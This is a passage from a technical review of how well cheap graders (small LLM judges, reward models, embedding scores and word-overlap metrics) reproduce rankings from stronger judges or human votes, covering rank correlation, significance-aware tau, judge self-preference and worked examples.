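The top system on each benchmark therefore never changed from run to run, whichever judge did the grading. Lower positions were less stable. The lowest tau between any two runs of the same judge was 0.69, or seven reversed pairs out of 45. Sonnet 4.5's top three on Arena-Hard included different systems in at least 51% of comparisons between runs. Haiku almost never changed a verdict, but its top five still changed in at least 36% of comparisons because the fifth and sixth systems were nearly tied.

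Six or seven of the nine neighbouring pairs on Arena-Hard were unresolved, mostly because of item noise from the limited number of prompts. A judge that gave the same verdicts on every run would still have left five to seven pairs unresolved. Run-to-run noise alone left three or four unresolved, but item noise also left nearly all of these unresolved. On AlpacaEval, which has more prompts, two to four pairs were unresolved. Ayyagari used a 95% cutoff, and a slightly stricter cutoff of 97.5% would have added at most one unresolved pair per judge.

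A set of systems with larger gaps between them would have fewer unresolved pairs than these ten. But *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, shows the same pattern. GPT-4o Mini graded 200 outputs per task ten times, and the confidence intervals for the average scores were about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

The flip rates may be too low because Ayyagari did not disable caching. This could explain part of Haiku's apparent consistency. All the judges also ran on one cloud platform, so the differences between them may come partly from how the platform served each model.

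### When the judges disagree with each other

The rerun figures provide a baseline for Ayyagari's comparisons between judges:

| Judges | Tau, Arena-Hard | p-value | Pairs reversed, of 45 | Tau, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | <0.001 | 3 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.009 | 8 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.42 | 0.11 | 13 | – |
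| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0.78 | 0.001 | 5 | 0.91 |
| Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.03 | 10 | – |
| Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.001 | 5 | – |

On Arena-Hard, tau between runs of the same judge was 0.96 for Gemini and 0.90 for Sonnet 4.5. If the two judges had differed only through run-to-run noise, the tau between them would have been around 0.9. It was 0.64, lower than between any two runs of the same judge, so noise cannot explain most of the disagreement. For Gemini and Sonnet 4.6, tau is not significant, because there were 13 reversals and the exact test for ten systems requires 11 or fewer.

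Gemini and Haiku were much closer, with a tau of 0.87 on both benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, that is three reversed pairs, compared with an average of about one between two of Gemini's own runs. The two Sonnet versions ordered five pairs differently, compared with about two between runs of the same version. Updating the reference judge during a study can therefore change the ranking more than rerunning the same version does.

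The Arena-Hard figures should be treated with caution because Ayyagari limited the systems' responses to 2,048 tokens (words or word fragments), which cut off about 13% of the answers. Some judges may have penalized incomplete answers more than others. Few AlpacaEval answers were cut off, and agreement there was generally higher. The truncation could also explain why only Gemini ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro above Alibaba's Qwen3-235B on Arena-Hard, a result that otherwise looks like Gemini favoring its own responses.

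The disagreements were mostly in the middle of the ranking, where neighbouring systems often could not be separated. Some of the eight pairs that Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 ordered differently may therefore be pairs that neither judge could separate.

### Disagreement that more items cannot remove

Anand's study shows what remains when noise from items and reruns is gone. He collected 350,000 scores from nine judges on four sets of prompts, and divided the variance into parts due to the systems, items, judges, reruns and their combinations. For a ranking based on *n<sub>i</sub>* items, *n<sub>j</sub>* judges and *n<sub>r</sub>* runs, the error variance is

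σ²<sub>si</sub>/*n<sub>i</sub>* + σ²<sub>sj</sub>/*n<sub>j</sub>* + σ²<sub>sij</sub>/(*n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>*) + σ²<sub>e</sub>/(*n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>j</sub>n<sub>r</sub>*)

The term σ²<sub>sj</sub> measures how much judges differ in how they treat particular systems. It is divided only by the number of judges, so adding items or runs doesn't reduce it. With one judge and unlimited items, the reliability of the scores can't exceed σ²<sub>s</sub>/(σ²<sub>s</sub> + σ²<sub>sj</sub>), where σ²<sub>s</sub> is the variance between systems. In this model, this ratio is also the expected correlation between two judges' scores for the systems.

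When six current judges scored single responses to prompts from MT-Bench, an older benchmark, the limit was 0.80. It fell to 0.60 when Anand added three other judges, including a deliberately weak one. If the systems' scores are roughly normal, a correlation of 0.80 corresponds to a tau of only about 0.59. When the judges compared pairs of responses in both orders, the limit rose to 0.986, or a tau of about 0.89. This higher limit is consistent with Ayyagari's results on AlpacaEval but not with the low values on Arena-Hard, which is another reason to suspect the truncated answers.

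### Counting only the differences that matter

Ordinary tau penalizes a candidate for reversing any pair of systems, even if the reference shows no significant difference between them. Search engine researchers have developed several alternatives. Cormack and Lynam proposed the simplest, which computes tau only on pairs that differ significantly in the reference ranking. It doesn't take into account whether the candidate can separate those pairs too, so a candidate that puts three systems in the right order gets a perfect score even if it finds no significant difference between any of them.

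Kutlu, Elsayed and colleagues (2018), in *When Rank Order Isn't Enough*, propose a measure that takes account of significance in both rankings. Each pair receives a penalty *P*:

| Order of the pair in the two rankings | Significant in both | Significant in one | Significant in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 | α | 0 |
| Reversed | 2 | α + β | β |

The significance-aware tau is the average of 1 − *P* over all pairs. It equals the ordinary tau when α = 0 and β = 2. Kutlu and colleagues use α = 1 and β = 0.5 in their comparisons of evaluation methods, so a reversal significant in neither ranking receives a quarter of the penalty of one significant in both.

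In 11 TREC collections, between 22% and 37% of the pairs of systems were not significantly different. Using a significance-aware tau sometimes changed which cheap method looked best. In one case, 30 search systems were ranked using labels from crowd workers and from professional assessors for the same sample of documents, and both rankings were compared with one based on the full set of professional labels. The crowd workers' ranking had the higher ordinary tau (0.937 to 0.905), but the professionals' ranking had the higher significance-aware tau (0.873 to 0.854). These differences are small, and the result depends on the choice of α and β.

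In *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* ("qrels" are relevance labels), Otero, Parapar and Ferro (2023) avoid those weights by reporting precision and recall. Precision is the share of the candidate's significant differences that the reference also finds, and recall is the share of the reference's significant differences that the candidate also finds. The researchers also correct for testing many pairs at once.

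They applied these measures to methods that save money by labelling fewer documents. On a 1999 TREC collection with 71 systems, one method used 6% of the labels and had a tau of 0.94, with a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.96. That tau implies about 75 reversed pairs, but none of them was significantly different under either set of labels. On a 2021 collection with fewer labels to start from, the same method used 9% of them and had a tau of only 0.49. About 550 pairs were reversed, but only about 13 of them were significantly different under either set. More seriously, the method missed most of the real differences, with a recall of 0.41.

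Precision and recall leave out the pairs that both graders find too close to separate. McKechnie, McDonald and Macdonald (2025), in *Measuring Hypothesis Testing Errors in the Evaluation of Retrieval Systems*, therefore also calculate both measures for non-significant pairs. In one of their examples, a candidate with a tau of 0.92 found as many significant differences as the reference, but ten were false and it missed ten real ones. They also tested relevance labels from Meta's Llama 3 on TREC's 2020 collection. The labels gave a tau of 0.855 and only three false differences, but missed 384 of the 714 real ones.

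*Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Otero, Parapar and Barreiro, 2024) found the opposite problem with GPT-4's labels. On five collections, using one common measure of search quality, these labels detected 92–98% of the significant differences found with human labels. They also produced false positives, giving significant differences for 54–94% of the pairs of systems that the human labels could not separate. GPT-4 had labelled several times as many queries as people had, which makes small differences easier to detect. With equal numbers of queries, the false positive rate fell to 36–67%.

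Some of these "false" positives may be real differences that didn't show up in the human labels because too few queries were labeled. The same can happen when a developer runs a cheap grader on more items than they can afford to grade with the reference judge. Low precision is then a reason to examine the extra differences, but it doesn't prove that they are spurious.

### The running example

Suppose the gap between any two of systems A to F has a standard error of about one point under both judges and 0.005 under the embedding score. With a Bonferroni correction for 15 pairs, a gap must be about three standard errors wide to be significant. Under both judges, every gap is then significant except the one between C and D, where the small judge scores D one point above C. Under the embedding score, every gap is significant except A–D, B–D and C–E.

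| Measure | Small judge | Embedding score |
|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau, all 15 pairs | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| Kendall's tau, 14 pairs the reference judge separates | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Significance-aware tau (α = 1, β = 0.5) | 0.97 | 0.53 |
| Precision | 14 of 14 | 10 of 12 |
| Recall | 14 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

Leaving out the pair C and D, which neither judge can separate, removes the small judge's only reversal. The embedding score also reverses C and D, but by six standard errors, so it finds a difference that the reference judge does not. It puts D ahead of A, but not significantly. The embedding score and the reference judge find significant differences in opposite directions only between A and B, the two systems that the reference judge ranks highest.

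## What studies found when a smaller language model did the judging

The most useful evidence for a developer comes from studies in which a cheap judge and a stronger one grade the same outputs. Studies that compare judges with a human ranking are less direct, but they cover more judges and show more about where the cheap ones go wrong.

### Swapping a cheap judge for a stronger one

*Omni-Persona* (Lee et al., 2026) tested a direct swap of judges. Its benchmark gives a model several people's profiles, each with a photograph, a voice recording and some text, and asks about one person. In 391 of the 750 questions, the profiles contain the answer, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.4-mini judges whether the model found it. In the other 359, the person is missing from the profiles, and a keyword search checks whether the model declined to answer, as it should.

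The researchers had a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, regrade 11 systems' answers to the 391 answerable questions, using the same prompt. Sol and GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict on 81–92% of items, and Sol gave most systems lower scores. Spearman's rho between the two judges' rankings was 0.66 for the share of answerable questions that each system got right, and 0.91 for the overall score on all 750 questions. When Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the answers, the correlations with GPT-5.4-mini were almost the same (0.63 and 0.89). The same system ranked first under all three judges.

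The correlation of 0.66 is the better measure of the judges' agreement. The keyword search scored almost half of the questions identically whichever judge graded the rest, so the overall rankings would have been somewhat similar even if the judges' verdicts had been unrelated. Oh and colleagues report only rho, but a rho of 0.66 typically goes with a tau of about 0.47. With 11 systems, the judges would then order 14 or 15 of the 55 pairs differently.

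Some of this disagreement probably comes from systems whose accuracies are too close to rank reliably. In the benchmark's final results, which use updated systems, three systems answered between 51.2% and 51.4% of the answerable questions correctly, and three others between 40.7% and 41.7%. With 391 questions, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The judges' item-level agreement also varied by more than 11 points, apparently across systems, so Sol may have been stricter with some systems than others.

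The paper doesn't compare the two stronger judges' rankings with each other, so how much GPT-5.4-mini's size contributed is unclear. Larger judges can also disagree widely. In Ayyagari's tests on Arena-Hard, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed much more closely with the cheap Haiku 4.5 than with Sonnet 4.6.

### How closely frontier judges agree

Pires and colleagues had four frontier judges grade 23 systems' exam answers, and the tau between any two judges' rankings was 0.90 to 0.95. A cheap judge that reached a tau of 0.90 with one of them would therefore agree with it about as well as another frontier judge does.

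That benchmark favours agreement because the judges followed official marking schemes and the systems' average scores ranged from 1.8 to 7.0 out of 10. All four judges ranked the same five systems at the top and agreed on the order of the first two. Most of the differences between their rankings were further down, where five neighbouring systems had averages within 0.17 points of one another. Judges from the same developer did not agree more closely than others. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro had a tau of 0.897, one of the two lowest values, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 had the highest, at 0.945.

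Agreement was much lower in *ProactBench* (Harfi, Salimi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether systems notice needs a user has implied but not stated. Three judges used the same criteria to mark the same responses from seven systems as pass, partial or fail, with between 132 and 167 responses per system.

| System | Score from GPT-5.4 | Score from Claude Opus 4.7 | Score from Kimi K2.6 |
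|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69.2 | 63.7 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 62.1 | 64.6 | 64.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.7 | 53.4 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8 | 63.3 | 59.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54.3 | 56.8 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.5 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.1 | 53.1 | 52.5 |

GPT-5.4 ranked GPT-5.5 first, while the other two judges, Claude and Kimi, preferred Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B. Counting the reversed pairs gives a tau of 0.62 between GPT-5.4 and Claude, 0.43 between GPT-5.4 and Kimi, and 0.81 between Claude and Kimi. With seven systems, only the tau between Claude and Kimi is significant (exact p-values 0.07, 0.24 and 0.01).

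The systems' scores were close together. Each score had a 95% confidence interval of about six or seven points in either direction, and the top two systems' intervals overlapped under every judge. The scores GPT-5.4 gave ranged from 49.1 to 69.2, a span of about three times that margin. On the exam benchmark, the scores spanned more than eight times the top system's margin.

The judges also seem to have favoured their own developers' systems. Each judge scored its own developer's system higher than the other two judges did, although the judges' averages across all seven systems were within about one point of one another. All three would do this by chance about one time in 27. Without those three systems, Claude and Kimi agree on the order of all six remaining pairs and GPT-5.4 differs from them on one, though four systems are too few to prove much.

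A system with a large enough lead can still rank first despite such preferences. All three judges ranked GPT-5.5 first on responses given after the user said the task was finished. Its lead over the next system was 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 as the judge, 8.2 with Claude and 5.0 with Kimi.

### Five judges compared with human votes

Han and Kim tested three cheap judges and two larger ones in a study of 4,000 votes on nine systems. The judges saw each pair of responses in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Han and Kim preregistered the hypothesis that the median tau with the voters' ranking would be above 0.8. The median was 0.667, with a 95% interval from 0.556 to 0.722. They had also planned to test an open-weight judge, but dropped it for logistical reasons after seeing some of the other results.

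| Judge | Reasoning setting | Same result in both orders | Cohen's kappa with voters | Tau with voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low | 89% | 0.20 | 0.667 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low | 88% | 0.22 | 0.667 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 83% | 0.27 | 0.889 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | minimal | 86% | 0.30 | 0.889 |
| GPT-6 Luna | off | 79% | 0.05 | 0.167 |

The cheap judges had both the highest and the lowest taus. Consistency was a poor guide to agreement with voters. Opus was the least affected by the order of the responses, but it reversed six pairs of systems relative to the voters' ranking, compared with two for Haiku. Even the best judges had a kappa of only about 0.3, partly because each comparison had a single visitor's vote, which is a noisy measure of which response most people would prefer.

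The differences between the judges were similar in two separate sets of comparisons. On the 2,156 English comparisons, Haiku and Flash-Lite each had a tau of 0.94, Opus 0.61 and Luna 0.11. On the 1,471 comparisons in other languages, Haiku had a tau of 0.89, Flash-Lite 0.83, Opus 0.56 and Luna 0.17. Both sets covered the same nine systems, so this doesn't show that the judges would differ in the same way on other systems.

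Han and Kim also checked whether random mistakes could explain the taus. They simulated judges with the same share of ties as the real ones and the same rate of agreement with voters when they picked a winner, but placed the disagreements on random comparisons. Every real judge's tau was within the middle 95% of the simulated values. Even Luna's low tau could therefore have come from a judge that was often wrong but favoured no system, so they looked at which systems each judge's disagreements favoured.

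### Preferences for particular developers

The table below shows how much higher or lower each judge scored a developer's systems than the voters did. A win counts as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, so +0.10 equals ten extra wins in 100 comparisons. Each figure uses only comparisons between that developer's systems and other developers' systems.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
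|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.15 |

Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite scored their own developers' systems higher than the voters did. However, Haiku scored Anthropic's systems lower than the voters did, and Luna favoured Anthropic's systems over OpenAI's. Knowing who developed a judge is therefore not enough to predict which systems it will favour.

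The effect on tau depends on where the voters placed each developer's systems. They put Google's and OpenAI's systems in the top four places, followed by Alibaba's and Mistral's, with Anthropic's three at the bottom. Haiku and Flash-Lite raised the systems at the top and lowered the rest, which mostly widened existing gaps. Opus, Sonnet and Luna raised the systems at the bottom. Opus and Sonnet both moved Claude Opus 4 from seventh place to fourth, so at least three of the six pairs that each judge reversed involve that system. Moving all three Anthropic systems from the bottom to the top, with no other changes, would reverse 18 pairs, more than the 15 that Luna reversed.

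Haiku's and Flash-Lite's apparent favouritism may come from less random variation in their judgments. Random variation between voters pulls every system's average score towards 0.5, so a judge with the same preferences as the average voter but less random variation would score popular systems higher and unpopular ones lower than the voters did. Gera and colleagues found this pattern in several judges and called it decisiveness. Decisiveness cannot explain Luna's scores, which were higher than the voters' scores for the systems that voters liked least.

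If the preferences are real, the high taus may not carry over to other systems. With Anthropic's systems at the top of the human ranking, a judge that marks them down would start to reverse pairs, and one that favours them would look better. Before relying on a candidate judge's tau, a developer can check for such preferences by breaking down the judge's disagreements by the company that made each system, as Han and Kim did.

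Other studies also find that self-preference varies. Han and Kim note that in Arena's analysis, most of the 12 judges favoured related models' responses as well as their own. Gera and colleagues measured self-preference for five judges with four prompt formats each and, after correcting for decisiveness, found it significant in four of the 20 cases. Llama-3.1-70B raised its own win rate by 0.16 when it graded with verbal labels, but not at all when it gave a number from 0 to 100.

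Leniency can also look like self-preference. In Pires and colleagues' exams, Gemini 3 Pro scored its own answers 0.62 points higher than the other three judges did on average, but it gave 19 of the 23 systems the highest score they got from any judge. Claude 4.5 Opus scored its own answers 0.29 points lower than the others did.

### Reasoning settings

Luna's poor result may come from the model itself or from running it with reasoning turned off. Han and Kim couldn't separate the two because they ran each judge with only one setting, and developers offer different controls. Haiku also ran without reasoning and had one of the two highest taus, so turning reasoning off doesn't always ruin a judge's ranking. Opus and Sonnet ran with low-effort reasoning, so their results may not apply at higher settings. A developer should therefore test a candidate judge with the reasoning setting it will have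 in use, and test it again if that setting changes.

### Checking one judge with another

Han and Kim compared 33 pairs of systems directly, and the votes showed a significant difference in 23 of them. For those 23 pairs, they checked how often a judge also found a significant difference (coverage) and, when it did, how often it named the same winner as the voters (precision). They then counted only the conclusions on which two cheap judges agreed.

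| Judge or judges | Pairs with a conclusion, of 23 | Same winner as the voters |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 23 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 23 | 22 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 14 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19 | 17 |
| Haiku and Flash-Lite agree | 23 | 22 |
| Haiku and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |
| Flash-Lite and Luna agree | 8 | 7 |

Requiring two of the cheap judges to agree raised the average precision from 0.80 to 0.90, but the whole gain came from removing Luna's mistakes. Haiku and Flash-Lite were wrong about the same pair, so comparing them did not catch the error. Adding Luna removed 15 of the 23 conclusions, and the rest were no more accurate than Haiku's or Flash-Lite's alone. Without human votes, a developer could not tell whether two judges that agreed were right.

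More verdicts didn't help the judges that disagreed with the voters. Han and Kim drew random samples of 25, 50 and 100 verdicts per pair and looked for the smallest size that gave the voters' winner at least 95% of the time. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed only 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while eight pairs needed 50 or more human votes. None of these sizes was enough for Sonnet on six pairs, Opus on eight or Luna on 16. On those pairs, the judge's full set of verdicts either favoured the other system or was too evenly split to reach 95%.

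### Model size and prompt format

Older studies tested more judges, including several sizes of the same model. Gera and colleagues had each judge grade responses from 63 systems, 59 of which also appear in Chatbot Arena's human ranking. At its best settings, GPT-4o-mini had a tau of 0.81 with that ranking, almost the same as GPT-4o's 0.82. GPT-4o-mini did better with some prompt formats and GPT-4o with others. The table gives each judge's tau with Bradley–Terry aggregation.

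| Prompt format | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-405B | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100 | 0.774 | 0.804 | 0.805 | 0.798 | 0.668 |
| Verbal label | 0.773 | 0.798 | 0.787 | 0.722 | 0.723 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.700 | 0.752 | 0.672 | 0.765 | 0.741 |
| Comparison with a fixed opponent | 0.809 | 0.659 | 0.730 | 0.688 | 0.677 |

GPT-4o-mini scored higher than GPT-4o in three of the four formats, though by only 0.03 to 0.05, and much lower in the fourth, the comparison. The largest Llama model was well ahead of the smallest when they gave numbers, but behind it when the score was the probability of "yes". In an analysis of variance, the interaction between model and format had almost as large an effect as the model itself. Testing two judges with only one prompt can therefore lead to choosing the wrong judge.

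Gao and colleagues found a much larger gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They had every judge choose between pairs of responses from 18 systems, then aggregated the choices into rankings with a Bradley–Terry model. The table gives Spearman's rho between the human ranking and each of the rankings from nine of their 12 judges.

| Judge | AlpacaEval prompts | Arena Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.91 | 0.94 |
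| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

The prompt format probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In Gera and colleagues' study, GPT-4o-mini did best when it gave a numeric score. When it compared responses, which is closer to what Gao and colleagues asked of it, it fell well behind GPT-4o in that study too. GPT-4o-mini's 0.81 is also a tau in Gera and colleagues' study but a rho in Gao and colleagues', and a rho of 0.81 typically goes with a tau of only about 0.62. That roughly matches the 0.66 that Gera and colleagues found for GPT-4o-mini's comparisons on the same prompts, though only roughly, because the studies differ in other ways.

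Very small general-purpose models did badly in Gao and colleagues' tests. Llama-2-7B had a rho of −0.13 on AlpacaEval's prompts, no better than a random order. Among larger models, size predicted performance poorly. Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B are about the same size, but their rhos on those prompts were 0.49 and 0.90. Yet in Gera and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-72B grading with verbal labels had the highest tau of any judge, at 0.83.

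Training a model specifically to score responses can make up for its small size. In Gera and colleagues' study, URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a reward model with eight billion parameters, had a tau of 0.82, as high as GPT-4o's. Other reward models did worse, with best taus as low as 0.64. Larger reward models were not always better. The versions of InternLM2 with seven billion and 20 billion parameters both had a best tau of 0.73.

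A judge's accuracy on single comparisons doesn't reliably predict how well it ranks systems either. Gao and colleagues used the same responses and human verdicts from the AlpacaFarm data set to rank judges in two ways, by their accuracy on single comparisons and by how well they ordered the systems. The two rankings differed substantially. The second was much closer to the judge rankings from AlpacaEval and Arena Hard, even though those tests used other systems and prompts. How well a judge ranks one set of systems may therefore be a better guide to how well it will rank another than its accuracy on single comparisons.

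Uneven treatment of systems is a more direct warning sign. Across Gera and colleagues' 48 combinations of model and format, tau was lower when a judge's bias varied more from system to system (a correlation of −0.56) and higher when the judge was more decisive (0.55). These correlations partly follow from the definitions, because the researchers measured all three quantities against votes from the same source. Still, they fit the results for Luna, whose errors favoured one developer's systems.

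A small loss in tau can still matter. On the 59 search systems in Agichtein and colleagues' test, Claude Haiku 5.5's tau was only slightly below Sonnet 5.5's. Assuming no ties, Sonnet reversed about 41 of the 1,711 pairs of systems and Haiku about 71, and Haiku's much lower tau-AP suggests that many of the extra errors were near the top of the ranking. A developer might accept these errors if they only needed to discard weak systems, but perhaps not if they wanted to find the best one.

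### Equal agreement with people

How far apart two judges with similar taus can be depends on whether they reverse the same pairs. Suppose one judge has a tau of τ<sub>1</sub> with the human ranking and another has a tau of τ<sub>2</sub>, with no ties. If they never reverse the same pair, they disagree with each other on every pair that either reverses. If one judge's reversals include all of the other's, they disagree only on the extra ones. The tau between the two judges, τ<sub>12</sub>, must therefore satisfy

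τ<sub>1</sub> + τ<sub>2</sub> − 1 ≤ τ<sub>12</sub> ≤ 1 − |τ<sub>1</sub> − τ<sub>2</sub>|

If the reversals are unrelated, τ<sub>12</sub> is roughly τ<sub>1</sub> × τ<sub>2</sub>. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at their best settings in Gera and colleagues' study, τ<sub>12</sub> must lie between 0.63 and 0.985, and unrelated reversals would give about 0.66. Their nearly equal agreement with people therefore does not establish whether GPT-4o-mini would be a close or poor substitute for GPT-4o.

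Judges often share errors, which tends to raise the tau between them towards the upper limit. Most of Gera and colleagues' judges overrated a system called Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. All five judges in Han and Kim's study scored Mistral's and Alibaba's systems lower than the voters did. Judges also have preferences they don't share, which lower the tau between them. By the same limits, the tau between Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 must be between 0.56 and 0.78. A developer who required a tau of at least 0.8 with Opus would therefore have rejected Haiku, even though Haiku matched the voters more closely than Opus did.

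## What studies found when embedding scores or word overlap did the grading

Embedding scores and word-overlap metrics usually cost far less to run than even a small judge. But they measure how closely a response resembles a reference answer, and that resemblance only sometimes indicates whether the response is right.

### When resemblance preserves a ranking

A grader that checks whether a response contains the reference answer will reject some correct responses because they use other words. If it rejects the same share of every system's correct responses, the ranking stays the same. For example, if two systems answer 80% and 70% of questions correctly, and the check accepts 80% of each system's correct answers, they score 64% and 56%. But if the better system paraphrases more, so that the check accepts 70% of its correct answers and 95% of the other system's, the scores become 56% and 66.5%,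 and the order reverses.

Recognition rates are most likely to be similar across systems when a question has a short factual answer with one usual wording, such as a name or a year. A large difference in quality also makes the ranking less likely to change. If two systems were right on 80% and 40% of questions, the weaker system's recognition rate would have to be more than twice the stronger system's to reverse their order.

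An open-ended question has many good answers, and the reference is only one of them, so a system's score depends partly on whether it happens to choose the same points and phrasing as the person who wrote the reference. Length also affects the score. A useful explanation that isn't in the reference lowers BLEU, which measures the share of the response's words that match, while extra words can raise but never lower a version of ROUGE that measures the share of the reference covered.

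Different kinds of system may also word their answers differently. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, note that BLEU agreed poorly with human judgments in most translation contests between 2006 and 2012. They suggest this may be because strong rule-based systems tended to get low BLEU scores.

One changed word can also make an answer wrong while leaving it very similar to the reference. Take the reference "You should not take ibuprofen with this medicine" and these two answers:

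- **Wrong:** "You should take ibuprofen with this medicine."
- **Right:** "No, avoid ibuprofen while on this medicine."

The wrong answer contains seven of the reference's eight words, so its ROUGE-1 recall is 0.875. The right answer contains three, for a recall of 0.375. The wrong answer also has the higher F1 score, which accounts for answer length (0.93 against 0.40). ROUGE-L, which uses the longest sequence of shared words in the same order, gives the same figures. An embedding score will normally be higher for the wrong answer too. BERTScore matches each word with its closest counterpart, and seven of the eight reference words have an identical counterpart in a nearly identical sentence. Such mistakes change a ranking if some systems make them more often than others.

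### Short factual answers

Some of the best results for word overlap come from question answering. Breck, Burger and colleagues (2000), in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*, tested a program called Qaviar on 41 entries to a 1999 TREC contest. An annotator wrote an answer key for the 198 questions. Qaviar ignores common words, reduces the others to their stems, and accepts a response if it contains a large enough share of the words in the key.

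Qaviar's ranking had a tau of 0.920 with the official ranking, which used three human judges per question. Rankings based on a single human judge had an average tau of 0.956 with the official ranking. If there were no ties, Qaviar reversed about 33 of the 820 pairs of systems, and a single judge reversed about 18 on average. Qaviar agreed with 93–95% of the official verdicts on individual responses, but about 85% of the responses were wrong, so a grader that rejected every response would have agreed with about 85% of the verdicts.

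The test favoured Qaviar because the annotator wrote the key partly by looking at responses that the official judges had accepted, so it included wordings that a fresh key might have missed. The contest also limited responses to 50 or 250 bytes, which left systems little room to gain matches by writing more. Tau is likely to be lower when a developer writes the reference answers in advance and the systems can answer at any length.

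Breck and colleagues examined 72 responses on which Qaviar and the official judges disagreed, and found that Qaviar was wrong in 38. Half of those errors involved numbers, such as failing to match "10%" with "ten percent". Qaviar also ignores negation and word order, so "man bites dog" matches "dog bites man". For "why" questions, the answer key would have to list every acceptable synonym. For example, the judges accepted both "writing" and "recording" his revelations as reasons a man had wanted a typewriter.

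In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) tested two even simpler checks on nine language models' answers to 400 trivia questions. Each question came with a list of accepted short answers. The "contains" check passes a response if an accepted answer appears anywhere in it, while exact match requires the whole response to equal an accepted answer. They report a Spearman's rho of 0.99 between the human ranking and the "contains" ranking, averaged over random subsets of six models.

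Thakur and colleagues also had language models judge the same responses, and they published every score. This makes it possible to treat GPT-4 Turbo as the reference judge and compute each cheaper grader's tau with it:

| Grader | Pairs reversed relative to GPT-4 Turbo, of 36 | Tau with GPT-4 Turbo | Tau with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| "Contains" check | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
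| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| Gemma 2B | 9 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Exact match | 9 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

"Contains" did as well as Mistral 7B and better than Llama 3.1 8B. It reversed one pair of models, which GPT-4 Turbo scored only 1.5 points, or six questions, apart. The paper gives two GPT-4 Turbo scores for one of those models, and using the other score removes the reversal. Exact match and Gemma 2B each reversed nine pairs, but with nine systems, tau is significant only if eight or fewer pairs are reversed.

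The two checks differ so much because "contains" misses a similar share of each model's correct answers, while exact match misses far more for some models than for others. "Contains" scored every model 10 to 22 points below the human marks, but it credited each with 70–82% as many correct answers as people did. For exact match, that figure ranged from 83% for the base version of Mistral 7B to less than 1% for the chat version of Llama 2 13B, for which it accepted one answer and people accepted 226. Chat models tend to give longer replies, and a single extra word is enough to fail exact match.

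These results apply to short answers, because Thakur and colleagues told the models to be concise. A long response is more likely to contain the right name by accident. "Contains" would also mark as correct a response that lists several possible answers or mentions the right one only to reject it.

### Outlying systems and close ones

For longer texts, high correlations may come mostly from easy comparisons. Mathur and colleagues re-examined the metrics from the 2019 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) contest. They recomputed Pearson's correlation after removing systems whose human scores were far from the median.

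| Metric | Translation direction | Systems, before and after | Correlation with all systems | Correlation without outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | English–German | 22, 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| ESIM (trained, uses embeddings) | English–German | 22, 20 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| YiSi-2 (embeddings, no reference) | English–German | 22, 20 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| BLEU | English–Kazakh | 11, 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| BLEU | Gujarati–English | 11, 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

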